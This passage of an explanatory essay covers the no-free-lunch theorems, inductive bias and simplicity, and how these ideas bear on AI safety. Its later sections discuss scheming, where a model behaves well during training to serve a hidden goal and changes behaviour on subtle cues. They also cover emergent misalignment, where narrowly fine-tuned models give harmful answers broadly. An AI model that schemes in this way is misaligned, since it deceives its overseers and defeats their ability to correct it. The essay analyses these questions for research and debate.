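Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to where Wolpert puts the burden of proof. He held that people have no formal justification for using a particular learner unless they can show that the true prior favours it. His critics mostly accepted this and conjectured that our world has strong regularities, which Wolpert had never denied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked him to defend his weights and to explain what a probability distribution over learning situations is. If it represents someone's degrees of belief, the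 uniform distribution needs a defence, because philosophers and statisticians long ago stopped treating it as the neutral choice. Wolpert could also mean physical chances, but then he needs to explain what produces them.

In his later papers, Wolpert denies ever assuming a uniform prior. In 2021 he called it a "category error" to read the theorems as resting on epistemic assumptions, arguing that the uniform average is only a mathematical tool for comparing learners. He added that saying the real world is non-uniform gives no reason to choose one learner over another unless one also specifies *how* it is non-uniform. This is a good defence of the theorems, but it gives much less support to the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote from his work of the 1990s, because the algorithms are equivalent only under a particular set of weights.

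### A theorem without weights

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker statement that avoids the dispute. For any learner that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

For off-training-set error, this follows quickly from the original theorem. If a learner's average error over all targets is 1/2, its error must be at least 1/2 on some target. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs that target makes no mistakes there. The uniform average is just a tool here, as Wolpert says, since it doesn't appear in the conclusion. A textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David counts errors over all instances, including those already seen. If the learner has seen at most half of the instances, it can still be wrong on half of the others, which gives an error of at least 1/4.

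This version keeps the main lesson, that every data-only learner has a bias that will make it fail in some situations, and adds that another learner would have succeeded in some of them. But it does not imply that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, where every computable learner is strictly worse than another, which succeeds in all the same situations and in some further ones.

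Sterkenburg and Grünwald think most standard methods are not "data-only". Bayesian learning requires a prior, and minimizing training error requires a set of hypotheses to choose from. Such methods have two inputs, the data and a model, and the model contains the bias. One can then ask whether a method makes good use of whatever model it gets. Learning theorists have proved that, with enough data, minimizing training error over a suitably limited set of hypotheses will probably produce a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one in the set. Nobody can prove the same for *maximizing* training error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation over anti-cross-validation on similar grounds.

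These guarantees also hold in the coin-flip world, where even the best hypothesis in a small set performs close to chance. They therefore justify the method but not the choice of model, which the user must justify with reasons specific to the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that those reasons rest on further assumptions, which rest on others in turn, with no obvious end. Still, a scientist can make progress on why to expect a linear relationship between two particular measurements, but not on why to expect the universe to be learnable.

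### Whether simplicity escapes

People who want a bias that works everywhere usually propose simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real-world datasets and neural networks both tend towards low complexity, meaning that short programs can generate them, and that this shared tendency explains why one kind of model does well in so many domains. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, do not dispute the observation, but ask what the complexity is relative to and why past success with simple hypotheses should be evidence about the next problem.

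The no-free-lunch theorems prove that, without a prior bias, a learner can infer nothing about the next problem from past problems. This holds even if the learner has found out the entire target of every past problem. We can treat each problem as a single instance and its whole target as the label, so the original counting argument applies. Of all the mappings from problems to targets that fit the past record, equally many assign each possible target to the next problem.

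Evolution does not avoid this limitation either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. Each day, the creatures are tested on one number, and those whose functions return that same number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all survivors get those three right. If the initial population contained every function in equal proportion, only 1 in 19 of these survivors passes a test on a new number on the fourth day, the same rate as random guessing. They do better only if functions such as "return the input" were unusually common in the initial population.

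Ebtekar and colleagues take their starting bias from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of bits by combining the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving a program of L bits a weight of about 2^−L. The combined predictor therefore gives any sequence at least about 2^−L times the probability that the program gives it. Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability p to what happened has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the combined predictor's total loss exceeds the program's by at most about L bits on any sequence of any length.

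On a sequence of a million zeros, a predictor that always assigns 50% to each bit loses a million bits, while Solomonoff induction loses only a small number. On a million coin flips, Solomonoff induction loses at most the length of the short program that always predicts 50% more than the 50% predictor does. Wolpert accepts that one learner can do vastly better than another on a few targets and only slightly worse on the many others, but he denies that this is a reason to prefer it under the usual formulation of Bayesian decision theory. His position seems to give too little weight to the large gain on those few targets, although he could fairly ask how anyone knows the probability of encountering them.

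Solomonoff induction is not computable, so it can serve only as an ideal, not a practical method. What counts as simple also still depends on the choice of programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues address this dependence by letting programs consult all the information the learner already has, such as the contents of its disk and the web. A hypothesis then counts as simple if a short program can produce it from that information. They prove that another predictor can beat this version by more than a fixed constant only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

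This strong result shows that no realistic alternative would predict much better. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the predictions will be accurate. Wolpert objected that earlier work in this tradition assumes a particular prior and then finds, unsurprisingly, that some learners do better under it. That objection applies less to the new theorem, which holds for any data. But it does apply when someone uses the theorem to explain why a system predicted well, because that explanation also requires the data to have had a pattern the system could find.

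In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find the same gap in explanations of why neural networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks which do well on ordinary image datasets can also fit the training images almost perfectly when their labels are random. Such networks are evidently too expressive for the classical bounds to apply. A popular explanation for why they still generalize is that training tends to find a simple setting among all those that fit the data.

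Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a *set* of hypotheses, meaning its limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. A small set of complicated hypotheses has the same guarantee as a small set of simple ones. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the set of these curves has infinite VC dimension. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single hypothesis to generalization, though they don't claim to have surveyed every result.

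The nearest candidates are bounds for networks that compress into a short description. These bounds give meaningful numbers for real networks, but only if the networks that fit the data also compress well under a prior chosen beforehand. That depends on the data. If the labels were random, those networks would not compress well, and a preference for simple networks would not help on new images.

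## How the idea entered AI safety debates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped bring the idea from Mitchell's textbook into AI safety. His blog post *Inductive Bias* (2007) gives Mitchell's 1997 definition and suggests a more general one, in which a learner's inductive bias is its prior over sequences of observations.

Yudkowsky's example is an urn with ten balls. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. The chance that the next one is red depends on what the learner believed about the urn beforehand:

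| How the balls got into the urn | First ball red | Fourth ball red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone put in five red and five white | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Someone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and made each ball red with that probability | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| A monkey threw in balls, each with a 1/4 chance of being red | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Learners who assume the five-and-five urn and learners who assume the random number make the same prediction for the first ball, but the same three draws then shift their predictions in opposite directions. Under the monkey assumption, a learner never learns anything from the draws. If the monkey's balls had a 1/2 chance of being red, this assumption would be the equal weighting of the no-free-lunch theorem. Defining bias as a prior also covers learners that only rank hypotheses, which fit the 1997 definition poorly. Yudkowsky concluded that an inductive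 bias, like any other belief, helps if it is true and is worse than having none if it is false.

Some people in AI safety also draw a test from the theorems, the "no-free-lunch razor". Under this test, an explanation of a learner's success is wrong or incomplete if it leaves out what the world must be like for the learner to succeed. For example, the ability to approximate any function, which people sometimes cite to explain why neural networks generalize, cannot be the whole reason, since a learner that can represent every function can also represent every wrong one. The razor also implies that no algorithm can reliably extrapolate human values from examples without assumptions about what those values are like. That alone doesn't make the task hopeless, because recognizing cats in photographs also requires assumptions, and algorithms do it well.

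### Whether general intelligence is possible

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, used the theorems to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this because no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialized in the problem of being an octopus.

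Yudkowsky's answer, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI published, was much the one that Rao and colleagues had given to Schaffer: our world is not uniformly random. He compared rules for predicting a coin that may be unfair. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. One can work out what each rule would lose on average over 1,000 flips, in bits of log loss:

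| Coin's true chance of heads | Always predict 50% | Always predict 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1,000 | 841 | 846 |
| 7% | 1,000 | 1,789 | 371 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,004 |

Laplace's rule loses about 4 bits when the coin is fair and gains 154 or 629 bits when it isn't. It is more general than the 73% rule in the ordinary sense of the word. A human is more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern such as heads-tails-tails. Laplace's rule would treat that pattern as a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

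Chollet had also asked whether a human brain could control the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky's reply amounts to asking whether the brain has a restriction bias or a preference bias. The motor cortex might be like the 73% rule, which never changes its estimate, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Laplace's rule would then also start at 73%, but after 1,000 flips of the 7% coin its estimate would be about 13% and still falling.

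Later writers have mostly repeated this reply. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, did so in 2025, as did *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that prints out a brilliant scientific paper every few minutes, in every field, and notes that the theorem allows such an AI.

Chollet himself came close to this position in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he noted that the theorem's equal weights would not fit the tasks that matter in our universe. He still held that human intelligence is highly specialized, but now for empirical reasons. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They also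 handle puzzles in two or three dimensions but not in four. He rejected "universal intelligence" as a goal, while allowing that people may build systems with a broader scope than their own.

By then the argument no longer depended on the theorem. Yudkowsky had already agreed that humans are not absolutely general, and the remaining disagreement was about how much of the world's structure a single system can exploit, which experiments can address. The reply rebuts an argument that general AI is impossible, but, as Wolpert pointed out, knowing that the world is non-uniform doesn't show that any particular system has a suitable bias.

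### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, so that an AI system can pursue them. People don't always act in their own interest, so the system has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that a system cannot tell the two apart using behaviour alone.

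They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

Suppose that a woman always orders tea rather than coffee and always opens her umbrella in the rain. At least three pairs fit:

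| Planner | Reward for tea or open umbrella | Reward for coffee or closed umbrella | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | +1 | −1 | bring her tea |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | bring her coffee and take the umbrella away |
| Orders tea and opens the umbrella whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | nothing in particular |

The trick in the anti-rational case works for anyone. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

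(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

so if a rational woman with one set of preferences fits the data, an anti-rational woman with the opposite preferences fits them equally well. In fact *any* reward function fits, given a planner that ignores it.

This is worse than the problem in Mitchell's argument, where a teacher could always settle an unseen case by labelling it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't help. Asking her doesn't help either, since her answers are also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner can produce the same answers. The mistake can also be large, because an earlier theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

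Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons why preferring the simplest explanation fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair (p, R). One reason is that adding two minus signs takes very little code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

The absurd explanations are also close to the simplest possible. Any compatible pair of planner and reward can generate the behaviour, so the pair's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Pairing a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero barely exceeds this minimum, because the program only has to encode the behaviour and the zero reward. A sensible account of a person also has to specify where she errs and by how much, for example how far an irrelevant number would change the price she'd pay for chocolate, and why it would change the price of wine less. If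 that takes 100 extra bits, a simplicity prior gives the sensible account about 2^−100 times the weight of the absurd one.

The result about negatives and the near-minimal length of the absurd pairs can be proved for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but only by already knowing which pair that is. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are substantially longer, citing psychology and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple recipe. Even without that conjecture, the result about negatives means that a system cannot tell what someone wants from what they most want to avoid.

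The solution is to add assumptions about people. The most common is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. With the rewards in the table, a noisily rational tea lover orders tea 88% of the time, and a coffee lover 12% of the time. Ten cups of tea in a row are then about 485 million times as likely from the tea lover, so an observer who makes this assumption can quickly tell the two apart. However, any regular mistake then counts as a preference, so a smoker who tries and fails to quit every evening appears to love smoking.

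Other researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann found another approach promising, which starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit systematically irrational behaviour. They also point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set would be enough for a system to learn the rest from data.

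That hope seems reasonable, but the assumptions would not be neutral, because whoever chooses them partly decides what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational.

### Which goals training produces

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about what goals an AI system will acquire. The worry is "scheming", in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves a hidden aim. Training cannot separate such a model from one that behaves well for its own sake, because both get a high reward.

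Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for this worry in a 2023 report. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to seek high reward in training. There are therefore "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to pick one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version: there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

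Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get the 992 training problems right, a typical one gets about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 right, the same as random guessing. Real networks do far better, and wider networks usually generalize better even though they can represent more functions.

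Networks generalize even though they can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%, and the bad networks' parameters were often close to those of the good ones. So gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, does not choose at random among the functions that fit.

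This refutes the argument if it counts functions, but a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that proponents such as Evan Hubinger say they mean something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), whose lead author was Hubinger, gave the idea of scheming its modern form.

Counting programs or parameter settings instead gives a different answer. Suppose, as a simplification, that a network has room for a program of 20,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes 200 bits, the other 19,800 can be anything, so 2^19,800 settings implement addition. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits, which leaves 5,800 free, so 2^5,800 settings store the table and behave arbitrarily on other inputs. Although addition is only one function, it has 2^14,000 times as many settings as the table. Counting this way leads to the correct prediction that the network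 will generalize, so the overfitting example does not refute this kind of counting argument.

It also no longer gives an easy argument for scheming. Someone would have to show that schemers take up more settings than honest models do, and nobody has. Belrose and Pope doubt that "simplicity" can help here, because if it means a short description in an efficient language, it is just another word for likelihood. They think that what we know about networks points against scheming, for instance because networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. And gradient descent does not pick settings at random either, so a count of settings is at best an approximation:

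| What gets equal weight | Prediction for addition | What one would need to know about scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Every function that fits the training data | fails on new problems | how many functions count as schemers |
| Every parameter setting that fits | succeeds, if addition has a short program | what share of the settings are schemers |
| Every run of gradient descent | succeeds, as experiments show | how often training produces schemers |

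The last row matters most in practice, and there the comparison with overfitting is weaker than Belrose and Pope suggest. An overfitted network fails on held-out data, so researchers could discover that training avoids overfitting, but a competent schemer would do well on that data too. Neural networks' success on new data is therefore good evidence against overfitting but very little evidence about hidden goals.

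Belrose and Pope also reply that goals are the wrong thing to count. They regard a goal as a summary of a system's behaviour, not as a separate part whose content is set by training. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operations and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the planner might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. If they are right, the question to ask is which behaviours carry over from training to new situations, and researchers have begun to measure that.

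### What fine-tuning favours

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that when they trained a language model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this "emergent misalignment". Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used it to study inductive bias in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

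The set-up resembles Mitchell's. Suppose the training data consist of bad medical advice. Both "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything" fit every training example. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general version. The team explained in an earlier post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, that they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains to get the narrow version. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. The team did this with a single vector added to the model's internal activations and with small sets of extra weights in two sizes.

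The model could therefore have learned the narrow solution, but training produced the general one. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more stable and more efficient. One commenter on the earlier post suggested that a narrow solution has to detect whether a question is medical and is penalized heavily when it gets this wrong, while a model that is always harmful never has to check. That would make "harmful everywhere" the simpler rule, much as "sunny" is simpler than "sunny with a strong wind".

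In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 training schedules on one model and one kind of data, and found none that combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well-aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from what the model had already learned, not only from gradient descent.

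The size of the emergent misalignment effect remains uncertain. It appears even when researchers train very little of the model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it with minimal additions to nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely due to differences in response length. After they equalized the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* likewise finds that longer test prompts substantially change the amount of misalignment measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

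Even so, the experiments count against one of Belrose and Pope's stronger claims, that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". The models in these experiments generalized in a way that nobody wanted and that experts did not foresee. The experiments are not evidence for scheming, because the models gave their harmful answers openly, and a researcher could find the problem by asking a few unrelated questions.
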